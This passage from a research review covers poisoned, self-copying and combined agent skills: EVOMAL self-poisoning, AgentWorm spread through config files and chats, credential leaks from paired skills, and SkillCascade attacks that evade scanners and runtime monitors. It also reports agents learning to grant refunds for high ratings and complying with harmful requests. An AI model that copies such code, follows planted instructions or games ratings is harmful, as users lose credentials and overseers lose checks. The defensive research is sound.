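| *SkillPoison* | Choice of true records, and notes on them | Failures caused by an over-general rule | 17.86% to 95.71% |
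| Lin and colleagues | Tasks only, 20 by default | Planted behaviour when the agent runs | 59.3% to 100% |

The percentages in the table measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the attacks. The table does show that an attacker needs little direct control. Checking that records are authentic would not stop the last two attacks, because the recorded runs really took place.

*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the harm carried over into later, harmless tasks, using 21 combinations of an agent and a method for learning skills. Each agent worked through 18 tasks, half of them malicious, and then did three ordinary tasks in a new session that kept only the skill library. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session and 15 caused harm there.

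SkillClaw did much better in these tests than in PoisonedEvolution. It carried harm into the new session in none of the tasks with Claude Code and in only 1.3% with OpenClaw, the same rate as an agent that learned nothing. For another method, EvoSkill, the rate was between 25.3% and 30.7% on every agent. SkillClaw's policy of skipping weak evidence may have been enough against these malicious tasks, which were not built to persuade its evolver in particular.

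### Unsafe skills without an attacker

When Mao and colleagues replaced all the malicious tasks with ordinary ones, harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. The test counted only the completion of specific harmful goals, so the lower figure doesn't establish that honest experience is safe. Studies that looked for less obvious failures found many more.

Some of these failures are shortcuts that earn a good score. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which nobody tried to mislead the agent, and tested it every ten rounds. It behaved well until round 60, when its safety dropped sharply. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and begun to associate refunds with high ratings.

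In a larger test, the researchers gave seven leading models of the time a history of past cases in sales, service, medicine or finance. In more than 60% of cases, several models, including GPT-5, chose what had scored well before over what the person needed. None did so without the history. Because the researchers wrote these histories by hand, the result shows how readily a model follows a misleading record but is little evidence of how often such records arise. These agents kept their lessons in private memories, but if an evolver promoted a lesson that favored refunds, every connected agent would start offering them.

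Automated tests can miss shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues point out that when a system generates tests for its own new skills, a pass may show only that the code doesn't fail immediately. The row-deleting spreadsheet skill would pass a test for error values every time, because it deletes the rows that contain them.

Insecure tools are another source of harm. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. The first task was harmless and led the agent to write a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive into a folder. The second gave it reason to use the tool where security mattered, such as on an archive that might contain a file path leading outside that folder. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. The 76% cited earlier from the same paper was for GPT-4o, the worst of the eight.

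In about half of the unsafe cases, the stored tool was flawed. In the rest, the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the new situation required. A scan of the library could reveal the flawed tools, but it would find nothing wrong with a sound tool, even if most agents that loaded it used it carelessly.

A rule can also be right where an agent learned it and wrong elsewhere. SkillPoison exploits this, but the problem can arise without an attacker, since any evolver that summarises a session has to decide which details to leave out. *Skill-V* (2026) observes that such libraries respond to failures by adding skills and seldom revisit old ones as new evidence arrives. Its system gives skills explicit boundaries and revises them when task outcomes contradict them. That should correct a rule that makes tasks fail, but it would not correct one that causes harm while the task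 succeeds.

Even skills with nothing wrong in them can make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models gather experience from harmless tasks only, and all seven then carried out more harmful requests than before. On one set of web tasks, the share of harmful requests GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 51%. It was 38% when the researchers replaced the experience with other text of the same length, so the longer prompt did not cause the rise. Zhao and colleagues attribute it to the content of the experience, which is mostly ways to complete tasks and rarely includes reasons to stop. Adding records of refusals helped, but it also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

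*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect with skills. In one example, an agent refused to microwave a phone, but when given general instructions for household tasks, it microwaved the phone despite recognising the danger. Across five models and three benchmarks, harmless skills raised accuracy on ordinary tasks and the share of harmful requests that led to an unsafe action, each by 10.3 percentage points on average. Skills written by experts had a similar effect, so poor automatic writing is not the only cause.

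Improving the skills made agents even less safe. After 100 rounds of revision guided only by results on ordinary tasks, accuracy had risen by a further 9.6 points and unsafe actions by a further 4.9 points. Skills also led to more unsafe actions than the raw trajectories they came from, which suggests that promoting trajectories to skills adds some of the risk. The models were small, and stronger ones may resist better. The requests were also harmful to begin with, so the skills increased compliance with harmful requests rather than causing harm on harmless ones.

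### Why honest contributors teach the same shortcut

An evolver that favours repeated lessons works well if mistakes are rare and independent. If an agent makes a particular mistake at random in 1% of sessions, only about one in 300 batches of 30 sessions will contain it three or more times. If the mistake is instead a shortcut that agents take in 30% of sessions because it works, more than 99% of batches will contain it at least three times. When Chen and colleagues varied the number of false records with one strong evolver, three in a batch of 30 were enough in all 25 trials.

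Honest users' agents are likely to arrive at the same shortcut. Many of them run on the same model, which tends to try the same things first. They do similar tasks with the same tools, and the same test or user rating determines whether a session counts as a success. Ni and colleagues treat an edit that recurs across independent patches as evidence of something general about the task. But thirty patches from one model, graded by one test, are far from independent, and an edit that recurs across them may reflect a weakness of the model or a gap in the test.

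The harm is often missing from the records too. A user may not notice that a workbook has lost 40 rows until a month later, after the session has gone into the pool as a success. The evolver then receives many sessions in which deleting rows worked and none in which it caused trouble. Requiring support from more users would only strengthen the case for the bad rule.

Once the skill reaches every agent, they will follow it in new sessions, and those sessions will appear to confirm it. Chen and colleagues warn of this loop for poisoned skills, but it does not require an attacker. Their experiments ended after a single update, so they did not measure how quickly the false confirmation builds up.

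## How a bad skill copies itself through agents that write skills

Agents that write their own skills usually read existing ones first, as examples. If an example is malicious, the agent may copy the harmful part into its new skill. The new skill goes into the library, where the next agent can use it as an example. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) followed this copying for several rounds.

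### From a planted example to a stored copy

As in Voyager, the skills in *EVOMAL* are small programs that the library finds by their descriptions. The attack goes like this:

1. An attacker publishes a few malicious skills that look like ordinary programming helpers.
2. An agent starts a task, and the library returns the five skills with the most similar descriptions. One of them is malicious.
3. The agent reads the code of all five and writes a new skill for its own task. It copies the harmful code along with the useful parts.
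4. The agent runs the new skill and stores it under a name of its own choice.
5. A later task retrieves the copy, and the agent working on that task may copy it again.

The attacker's skill never has to run. After the fourth step, the harmful code is in an honest contributor's skill. Deleting the attacker's skill does not remove that copy, and a list of known malicious skills would not include the contributor's skill. Wu and colleagues call this self-poisoning.

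The planted skills encouraged copying by presenting the harmful code as a standard part of the program. DeepSeek-V4-Pro copied the code in 41.8% of tasks with this presentation and still copied it in 11.1% without it. It also copied from harmless versions of the planted skills in 13.7% of tasks, so the 11.1% probably reflects its usual tendency to imitate examples.

### How often agents made a copy

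The main experiment used 153 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems from GitHub. Wu and colleagues chose tasks that involved programming tools, such as tools for running tests or reading source code, and asked the agent to write a reusable tool for each task. The library contained 232 harmless skills and 8 planted ones. The six models came from six companies, and none was a flagship model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

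Every model produced infected skills. The share of tasks that added one to the library ranged from 20.3% for GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.7 to 41.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The original eight infected skills led to 31 to 64 new ones, depending on the model. Nearly all the copies also ran and contacted a stand-in for the attacker's server, which the researchers hosted on their machine.

For an infection to happen, the library has to return a planted skill and the agent has to copy from it. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figures were:

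$$0.784 \times 0.533 = 0.418$$

The library returned at least one planted skill in 120 of the 153 tasks (78.4%), and the agent copied from a planted skill in 64 of those 120 tasks (53.3%). The retrieval rate was the same for every model because the search compares descriptions without using the model. The models therefore differed only in how often they copied. GPT-OSS-120B copied in about 26% of the tasks where it saw a planted skill. Larger models were not consistently safer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the largest of the six, copied the most.

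One planted skill infected 19.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's tasks, producing 30 new infected skills. The rate was 21.6% with two planted skills and 43.1% with sixteen, barely more than with eight. Extra planted skills raise the rate only by making it more likely that one of them is among the five results, and eight skills already provide most of this effect. An agent that imitates an example needs only one, unlike the evolvers in PoisonedEvolution, which responded to repeated evidence.

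Wu and colleagues also found that cutting the number of harmless skills from 232 to 64 raised the infection rate from 41.8% to 60.1%, because the planted skills competed with fewer harmless ones in the search. A small team's library may therefore be more exposed than a large one with the same number of malicious skills.

The attack worked best when the planted skills suited the task. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made an infected skill in 84% of the tasks from pytest, a testing tool, but in none of those from SymPy, a mathematics library. Across all 500 benchmark tasks, the rate was 25.8%. An attacker can also target one kind of task by rewriting only the planted skills' names and descriptions. This raised the rate for Qwen3-Coder-Next to 86.7% on one group of only 15 tasks, the highest rate in the paper, but the model also copied from harmless versions of the skills in 46.7% of those tasks.

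The experiment made copying more likely than it might be in practice, because the agents had to write a new skill for every task and could not run an existing one. An agent with that choice would probably write fewer skills, and so make fewer copies, although it might run the attacker's skill directly. OpenHands and Claude Code, two widely used coding agents, had similar infection rates when they ran on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the result did not depend on one particular agent program.

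### After the planted skills are gone

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the infection would continue without the attacker's skills. In each round, an agent worked through all 153 tasks. The researchers then replaced a random half of the library's other skills with the same number of newly written ones. They removed the planted skills after the first pass and ran five more rounds.

With Qwen3-Coder-Next, the share of tasks that produced an infected skill rose from 34.6% to 68%, slightly above the 66.7% reached when the planted skills stayed in the library, so by then the attacker's originals were no longer adding to the spread. The share rose by about five percentage points to 29.4% with Gemma-4-31B, stayed roughly level with Devstral-Small-2, and halved over the five rounds with GPT-OSS-120B. The infection almost disappeared with MiniMax-M2.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, even though DeepSeek-V4-Pro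 had made the most copies in the main experiment.

The difference came from the kind of skills the models wrote. Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B tended to write general helpers, which the library kept returning for unrelated tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M2.7 wrote skills for one specific problem, which were rarely useful for later tasks. Developers would normally encourage models to write widely useful skills, but doing so also gave the harmful code more chances to spread.

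Replacing half the library every round is drastic. A separate test with DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept the planted skills available and varied the replacement rate. The infection did not grow when the researchers replaced a quarter of the library per round, but when they replaced three quarters, it reached 60.1% and was still rising when the test ended. A registry with hundreds of thousands of skills keeps most of its old ones, so infected copies would take much longer to make up a large share of it. A small library that agents fill themselves might change about as fast as the one in the experiment.

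### The reproduction number of a skill

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people that one infected person infects. Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to skills. One infected skill produces, on average, this many new infected skills in the next round:

$$\rho = c \cdot q \cdot \phi$$

Here *c* is the copy rate, the chance that an agent copies the harmful code when it sees the skill; *q* is the number of tasks per round that retrieve the skill; and *φ* is the survival rate, the share of newly written skills that make it into the next round's library.

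Suppose an infected skill for repairing one company's sales workbook comes up in 4 tasks per round. Agents copy from it a quarter of the time, and 60% of new skills survive:

$$\rho = 0.25 \times 4 \times 0.6 = 0.6$$

Ten such skills produce an average of six in the next round, 3.6 in the round after that, and fewer than one by the fifth round. The infection dies out without intervention.

Now suppose the skill is for opening workbooks of any kind and comes up in 10 tasks per round. Nothing else changes:

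$$\rho = 0.25 \times 10 \times 0.6 = 1.5$$

Ten skills now become 15, then about 22, and about 76 after five rounds. The growth has to slow eventually because the library and the number of tasks are limited. An infection with a reproduction number above 1 can die out by chance while there are only a few copies, but it is likely to survive once there are many.

Because the three factors multiply, reducing any one of them far enough stops the spread. Warning agents not to copy such code lowers *c*, and holding new skills back until someone approves them brings *q* to zero.

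### Where the prediction fails

Wu and colleagues estimated the three factors from the first pass of the experiment and compared the result with what happened over the next five rounds. The growth column shows the average change per round in the share of tasks that produced an infected skill:

| Model | Predicted reproduction number | Observed growth per round | Infection rate after five rounds, relative to the start |
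|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 7.33 | 1.15 | 1.97 times |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.44 | 1.04 | 1.19 times |
| Devstral-Small-2 | 6.55 | 0.98 | 0.92 times |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 0.87 | 0.50 times |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.78 | 0.50 | 0.03 times |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.51 | 0.46 | 0.02 times |

The model predicted growth in all six cases, but only two of the infections grew. Its numbers were also far too high. If every infected skill produced 7.33 others, one skill would have more than 20,000 descendants after five rounds.

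Part of the error comes from how the researchers measured *q*. They added each infected skill to the original library by itself and counted how many tasks retrieved it, which gave an average of about 18 for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Many infected skills cannot all be retrieved that often at once, because the library returns only five skills for each of 153 tasks. That makes 765 results per round, or an average of 3.3 for each of 232 skills. Using 3.3 instead of 18 lowers the prediction for Qwen3-Coder-Next to about 1.3, much closer to the observed 1.15.

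Even with the same correction, the prediction for DeepSeek-V4-Pro is still too high, at about 1.5. When its infected skills were measured one at a time, each was retrieved in an average of 12.3 tasks. In the full library, however, no task retrieved an infected copy during the five rounds, so none could spread. Other skills must have ranked above them every time. Wu and colleagues suspect that these were the model's own uninfected skills, which would have suited the same narrow tasks, but they did not test this.

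The copy rate doesn't explain the collapse either. In the four models whose agents retrieved infected copies, the agents copied from those copies at least as often as from the attacker's originals, and in three of the four, 34% to 44% more often.

An operator therefore shouldn't rely on a reproduction number that comes from testing skills separately. Counting how often real tasks retrieve a suspicious skill and its descendants would be more informative. Consistent with the results, the formula explains why a high copy rate alone is not enough for a bad skill to spread. But with these estimates, it could not distinguish the worst infection in the experiment from one that disappeared.

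### Spread between agents

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that infect each other directly, rather than through the library as in *EVOMAL*. The attack changes an OpenClaw agent's configuration file, which the agent reads at the start of every session. The changed file makes the agent run the attacker's instructions and try to infect other agents in its group chats. The agent can do this by sharing a link, sending the instructions as a message or recommending a malicious skill from ClawHub.

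The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models in an isolated test environment. A trial counted as a success only if the infection survived a restart, ran its payload and led the agent to pass it on. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. Infection through skills succeeded most often, at 82%, compared with 55% through direct messages and 51% through links. On four of the five models, the skill route succeeded in at least 87% of trials.

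Skills also carried the infection further than direct messages did. Zhang and colleagues tested chains of up to five agents, and the infection got through an average of 4.8 of the five steps via skills and 3.0 via direct messages. Each agent rephrased the messages a little, which gradually weakened the instructions, whereas a skill reaches the next agent as an exact copy of a file.

In the trials, an infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target, with up to eight turns of conversation in each. The success rate for DeepSeek-V3.2 was 78% with all attempts counted and 54% with only the first. According to the paper, infections would probably spread more slowly in real use, because real group chats contain other messages and people who might notice something odd, and some operators use stricter settings.

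### How much clean-up would stop it

*AgentWorm* uses the test results to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents. In each cycle, every infected agent contacts *k* others and infects each one with probability *a*, the attack success rate. A share *γ* of the infected agents is also cleaned each cycle, but these agents can be reinfected. With five contacts, one infected agent initially infects 5 × 0.40 = 2 others per cycle if the agents use Kimi-K2.5, and 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 if they use Minimax-M2.5.

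In this model, the outbreak settles at a level where new infections balance the clean-up. The share of agents infected at that point is:

$$I^* = 1 - \frac{-\ln(1-\gamma)}{\ln(1+ka)}$$

When 5% of infected agents are cleaned per cycle, 95% to 97% of all agents end up infected, depending on the model. When 50% are cleaned per cycle, 37% to 58% still end up infected. Zhang and colleagues conclude that clean-up frequency alone cannot prevent a large outbreak.

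Their own formula implies that it can, if the clean-up rate is high enough. The infected share reaches zero when the two logarithms are equal, which happens when

$$(1+ka)(1-\gamma) = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \gamma^* = \frac{ka}{1+ka}$$

The first equation gives the share of infected agents that operators must clean to keep an outbreak from growing. Suppose 100 agents are infected, each contacts five others, and the attack succeeds 40% of the time. They infect 200 more, making 300, so the operators have to clean 200 of the 300, or 67%, to get back to 100. If the attack succeeds 84% of the time, the 100 infected agents become 520, and the operators have to clean 420, or 81%. Cleaning a larger share in either case makes the outbreak shrink.

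The number of contacts matters at least as much as the success rate. The five contacts are an assumption rather than a measurement, so the following table applies the same formula to other values:

| Contacts per cycle | Clean-up needed at 40% attack success | At 63% | At 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 39% | 46% |
| 2 | 44% | 56% | 63% |
| 5 | 67% | 76% | 81% |
| 10 | 80% | 86% | 89% |

If the infection spreads through one malicious skill, the registry's operators can reduce its contacts for every agent by taking the skill down. In the table, cutting contacts from five to one lowers the necessary clean-up at 40% success from 67% to 29%. The model does not include this option because it treats clean-up as happening one agent at a time. Taking the skill down would help less if infected agents could switch to links or messages, or had already written their own copies.

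The difficulty of cleaning 67% of infected agents per cycle depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the model does not specify. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested a similar attack on three agent frameworks and found that its speed depended mainly on how often agents woke up to do scheduled work. If they wake every few minutes, people could not keep up without automatic detection. The agents are unlikely to remove the infection themselves. In *AgentWorm*, it was still in the configuration file after five restarts in all 90 trials that tested this.

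The spread in Zha and Wang's tests depended on messaging. When they turned it off on one framework, an infected agent stayed infected but could not infect others. This corresponds to zero contacts in the formula, in which case no clean-up is needed to stop new infections.

### Uneven contacts

The clean-up thresholds assume uniform mixing, in which every agent has the same number of contacts and is equally likely to meet any other. Skill libraries don't mix uniformly. Installs are concentrated on a few popular skills, and in *EVOMAL* the library never showed agents DeepSeek-V4-Pro's infected copies.

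*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) gives some idea of the effect of uneven contact. It simulates personal assistants that never communicate directly but whose users share files. An infected file changes the memory of an assistant that reads it, and the assistant may then infect the files it writes. The researchers ran three simulations of the largest size, 30 assistants, with each of four models.

An assistant infected early in these runs went on to infect between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, and the figure later fell below 1 as uninfected assistants became scarce. However, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the most infectious 20% caused 69% of all transmissions. Infections grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps, rather than accelerating as they would at the start of an outbreak with uniform mixing. The attack still eventually reached between 60% and 100% of the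 assistants.

The researchers designed the networks so that outbreaks would neither die out nor reach everyone too easily, so these figures are not estimates for real offices or libraries. The attack used an outside service that put a fresh copy of the harmful text into each file. In a test without that service, run on one model in smaller groups, a single infected file led to infection in 21% of assistants.

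Uneven contact can also make an outbreak harder to stop, because agents with more contacts are more likely to catch an infection and can pass it to more others. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) corrects for this by multiplying the infection rate by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the number of contacts divided by its mean. If agents have five contacts on average with a standard deviation of five, the correction doubles the infection rate. At 40% attack success, one infected agent then infects four others instead of two, and the clean-up threshold rises from 67% to 80%. The correction is approximate, but it shows that thresholds calculated by assuming uniform mixing may be too low.

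Spread depends on how contacts between agents are arranged as well as on how many there are. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracks a harmless codeword through teams of five agents and fits separate rates of spread and recovery for teams arranged as a star, a chain and a fully connected group. Rates from one arrangement may not apply to another.

Agents also differ in how easily they adopt something harmful. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, handle this with a table of reproduction numbers, one for each pair of agent types:

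$$K_{ba} = \frac{\lambda_{a \to b}\; q_{a \to b}}{\gamma_a}$$

This is the average number of type *b* agents that one infected type *a* agent infects. It depends on how often *a* passes material to *b* (*λ*), how likely *b* is to adopt it (*q*, here a probability) and how quickly *a* recovers or gets cleaned (*γ*). The overall reproduction number, which gives the long-run growth per generation, is the largest eigenvalue of the table.

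Suppose a library serves agents built on two models, and each infected agent infects 0.5 agents of its own type and 0.6 of the other. The infection would grow, because each infected agent infects 1.1 others in total, but an operator who monitored only one type would see 0.5 and expect it to die out. This could matter for a shared library in which one model writes general-purpose skills and another readily copies them. Each of the *EVOMAL* experiments had only one model writing new skills, so they did not test this combination.

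*Collective Loss of Control* does not estimate these numbers for any real system, and its experiments did not produce a self-spreading outbreak. On ordinary tasks, agents in the main tests took a harmful action in at most 5% of cases, but when they inherited another agent's half-finished harmful task, they carried it out in 40% to 95% of cases. An operator who tests agents only on ordinary work would therefore learn very little about how easily they pass on an infection.

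Because transmission is so concentrated, the choice of what to clean could matter more than the amount cleaned. If the most infectious 20% of assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* had infected nobody, the reproduction number would have fallen from 2.1 to about 0.65. The paper identified those assistants only afterwards, which is much easier than predicting them. In a skill library, the number of retrievals would be a reasonable guide to which skills will spread most, since a skill that agents rarely load has few chances to spread.

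Cleaning the agents is not enough if infected material stays in circulation. One file in *Share-Borne AI Virus* kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led directly or indirectly to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Another line of infection stopped for 23 steps and then resumed because its files were still in use. The clean-up thresholds leave out this source of reinfection because they are based only on contact with infected agents. Operators could clean 81% of agents every cycle and still see the infection return from a skill nobody had removed.

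## How harmless-looking skills cause harm in combination

The infected skills in *EVOMAL* contained harmful code that a careful reviewer could have found. In other cases, two skills each do something reasonable on their own but cause damage when the same agent uses both.

*Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes two harmless-looking skills that cause harm together. A backup skill copies the user's server keys and Amazon cloud credentials into an archive in a shared cache folder. A debugging skill by another author prepares material for technical support by uploading recent files from the same folder to a public clipboard site, on the assumption that the folder contains only diagnostic files. An agent that runs the backup skill and then the debugging skill publishes the user's credentials.

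An attacker can trigger this without changing either skill, by controlling a web page whose text the agent follows as instructions. A user might also trigger it by accident, by asking for support soon after a backup. Gandhi and colleagues call this a composite vulnerability, meaning a weakness that arises when two or more skills interact, though each is harmless or only slightly risky on its own.

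### How skills affect one another

The backup and debugging skills interact through shared files. Skills can also pass data through environment variables, which are named settings that other programs on the machine can read. In both cases, neither skill's author needs to know that the other skill exists.

The context window is a more general channel, because whatever a skill outputs goes into the text the model reads when it uses the next skill. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (Zhu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model treats this earlier output as authoritative, so one skill can influence both which skills the agent chooses later and how it uses them.

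The order in which skills run also matters. If the debugging skill runs before the backup, it uploads no credentials. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) gives a subtler example, in which the output of a security audit makes a later installation look justified.

Finally, an agent can combine the permissions of its skills. An agent with a research skill that only reads files and a helper skill that only contacts websites can send files to an outsider. A skill's own list of its tools doesn't normally prevent this, because the agent's settings determine what the agent may do.

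Whether a pair causes harm also depends on the task. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* therefore assigns risk to a path through several skills rather than to the skills themselves. For a path *π* in a task context *h*, the risk combines two probabilities:

$$\text{risk} = a_\pi(h) \times q_\pi(h)$$

Here *a* is the chance that the agent takes the path, and *q* is the chance that the path leads to harm if taken. Suppose an agent runs the backup skill shortly before the debugging skill in 2% of support requests, and half of the resulting uploads contain credentials. The risk is then 1% per support request. A user who never asks for support faces no risk from this path.

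### Safe parts and safe combinations

*Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states as a theorem that safe skills can form an unsafe combination, although every skill in a safe combination must itself be safe.

The theorem treats a skill *s* as a set of capabilities, such as reading a file or sending data. Its capability space, *G(s)*, contains every ordered sequence of those capabilities that uses each at most once. *Q* is the set of safe sequences, and ⊕ means installing two skills together. The theorem then says:

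$$G(s_i \oplus s_j) \subseteq Q \;\Rightarrow\; G(s_i) \subseteq Q \;\text{ and }\; G(s_j) \subseteq Q$$

Suppose one skill can only read a file and another can only upload data. Each allows one sequence on its own, but together they allow four: read, upload, read then upload, and upload then read. Only "read then upload" can leak the file, and it requires both skills.

A second theorem concerns the sequences that exist only in the combination:

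$$E_{ij} = G(s_i \oplus s_j) \setminus \big(G(s_i) \cup G(s_j)\big)$$

Two safe skills are unsafe in combination exactly when *E*, the set of capability sequences that the pair allows but neither skill allows alone, contains an unsafe sequence. *E* grows quickly with the number of capabilities. Suppose each skill has two capabilities, the skills share none, and a sequence uses each capability at most once. Each skill then allows four sequences alone, but the pair allows 64, of which 56 are new.

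Both theorems follow almost immediately from the definitions. Every sequence available with one skill is still available when a second is added, so if the larger set is safe, the smaller ones must be too. If neither skill alone allows an unsafe sequence, any unsafe sequence must require both. The theorems do not show how many of the sequences that require both skills are harmful, or whether an agent would ever carry them out.

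The theorem's first half also depends on counting everything an agent could do. In practice, one skill can make another safer. A skill that uploads log files may leak passwords on its own, but not if another skill removes the passwords first. The pair is still unsafe under the definition, because the agent could skip the removal. An operator who runs the pair and sees no leak therefore cannot conclude that the upload skill is safe by itself.

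According to a third theorem, a tool that checks skills separately cannot observe the unsafe sequences in *E*. This is true of a tool that looks for complete attacks, but a reviewer could still object to a debugging skill that publishes files without checking their contents.

### How often ordinary skills combine badly

Zhou and colleagues also tested real combinations. They collected 4,000 public skills and, for each of eight harmful outcomes such as credential theft, picked 70 pairs with complementary capabilities. An OpenClaw agent used each pair in an isolated environment. They counted a trial as a successful attack only if the harmful effect occurred there.

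When the prompt contained hints that helped connect the two skills, unmodified pairs caused harm in 27.9% of trials with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 9.7% with GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024. Editing both skills to add about 40 tokens of instructions raised the rates to 73.8% and 32.1%. Between 92% and 97% of the edited skills still passed three scanners that check one skill at a time. Some failed SkillSafe, one of the three, even though the editing procedure was supposed to discard any version that failed it.

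In these tests, the attacker chooses the skills and writes the task, so already controls much of what the agent does. A separate test came closer to an ordinary user's situation by using prompts that described only a harmless task. The deliberately chosen pairs of skills caused harm in 17% of cases, and random pairs in 3.1%. Editing the random pairs raised their rate only to 4.5%, because new instructions cannot supply a capability that both skills lack.

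Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, estimated how many pairs of skills have dangerous combinations of permissions. They searched 1,520 ClawHub skills for signs of eight capabilities and defined ten forbidden combinations, such as reading files and sending data out. On their own, 651 of the skills contained no forbidden combination, but the search flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those skills.

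Most of the flags were wrong. The search matched words as well as code, so it could count a skill as having a capability that its instructions only mentioned. A human reviewer checked 200 flagged cases with help from two language models. About 18% were real risks, after weighting by how common each combination was. This implies that roughly 4% of all the pairs are risky, if a pair's overlapping flags tend to be right or wrong together.

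The other 869 skills, 57% of the sample, each broke the policy on their own. At that rate, an agent with five randomly chosen skills has a 99% chance of including at least one that breaks it. Checking pooled permissions would therefore flag almost every agent, mostly because of single skills rather than combinations.

An agent also won't always misuse the permissions it has. Wang and colleagues asked six models to download a script and run it, varying only the installed skills. The models complied in 11 of 18 trials with a pair of skills that supplied the necessary permissions, in 12 of 18 with an unrelated pair, and in 17 of 18 with no skills. In this test, how readily the model followed a dangerous request mattered more than the combination of skills. However, the request was explicit, so the test provides little evidence about harm that nobody asks for, as in the backup example.

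Gandhi and colleagues searched for composite vulnerabilities in 1,587 skills from 75 popular GitHub repositories. They found two and built working attacks for both. One combined a skill that searches past conversations with one that posts to the messaging service Slack. A malicious instruction stored in an old conversation could make the agent post an unauthorised message. GPT-5.2-Codex followed the instruction in 2 of 12 runs, and GLM-5 in 7 of 12.

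| Study | Pairs examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 211,575 | A risky combination of permissions | About 4% (estimate) |
| Zhou and colleagues | 560 random pairs | Harm in a test with a harmless prompt | 3.1% |
| Gandhi and colleagues | About 1.26 million possible pairs | A vulnerability with a working attack | 2 pairs |

If 3.1% of the pairs in the GitHub sample were harmful, there would be about 39,000 of them. Some of the difference comes from the stricter standard, which counted a pair only if an outsider could exploit it to do something the user had not authorised. The scanner may also have missed cases. None of the three studies examined which skills real users had installed together, so the risk to a typical user could be very different from all of these figures.

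### Attacks spread over several skills

An attacker can also design skills to be harmful only in combination. Zhu and colleagues call this a skill cascading attack and define it by three conditions:

- Each modified skill passes a single-skill scan.
- When all the modified skills run together on a realistic request, the harm exceeds a threshold *τ*.
- If any one skill returns to its original version, the harm falls to *ε* or less, where *ε* is much smaller than *τ*.

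In one example, three skills review a patient's prescriptions. The first plays down recently discontinued drugs in the patient's history. The second lowers the severity rating of interactions with those drugs, and the third leaves low-priority alerts out of the summary. A developer could defend each change as a way to reduce clutter, but together they hide a severe drug interaction from the doctor. The attack requires no new permissions, so a check for dangerous combinations of permissions would not detect it.

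Their automated system, SkillCascade, produced 213 working attacks from real ClawHub skills, using an average of 3.25 skills per attack. The researchers tested the attacks on OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex with eight models, and the average success rate was 89.4%. The rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.6 (76.5%) and highest against Qwen 3 72B (97.1%). The benchmark includes only attacks that had already worked once during construction, so 89.4% measures how well successful attacks carry over to other agents and models. Newly designed attacks would presumably succeed less often.

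In attacks with three skills, restoring any one of them to its original version cut the success rate to between 13% and 18%. Restoring two brought it below 10%. Defenders can therefore stop most of the harm by finding and removing one of the three skills.

Finding even one is difficult, though. All five single-skill scanners in the test approved more than 86% of the modified skills. Scanners that examined the whole set together did little better:

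| Scanner | Original sets approved | Modified sets approved |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-Scanner, fixed rules | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| SkillProbe's flow simulator | 86.0% | 81.7% |
| Language model reading all the skills | 88.2% | 83.0% |

The language model rejected 17% of the modified sets, but it also rejected 11.8% of the originals. If 100 of 10,000 sets were malicious, it would reject 17 of those and about 1,170 harmless ones. Showing a scanner all the skills is not enough without specifying what it should detect. Four defences that monitored agents as they ran also missed an average of 88.5% of the attacks.

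Zhu and colleagues got better results by prompting a language model to reason about consequences. The model first summarises what each skill does and under what condition. It then links these behaviours to look for a result that no single skill would produce, constructs a situation in which that result would occur, and judges whether it is unsafe. This reduced the approval rate by more than 30 percentage points for attacks in which each skill builds on the one before. The reduction was smaller when the harm came from separate pieces that were combined only in the final output, and smaller still for attacks that mixed the two designs.

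Another approach, used in a scanner built by Gandhi and colleagues, is to graph the connections between skills and trace the data that passes along them. On an adapted version of SCR-Bench, a benchmark of interacting skills, the scanner caught 665 of 668 risky sets and wrongly flagged 9 of 657 harmless ones. A language model without the graph caught 657 of the risky sets but wrongly flagged 362 harmless ones. The scanner's rules target the kinds of interaction that the benchmark was built around, which may inflate its results. It has not been tested on the SkillCascade attacks, where the connections between skills are often legitimate and the harm comes from small changes to the content.

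### Getting the skills installed together

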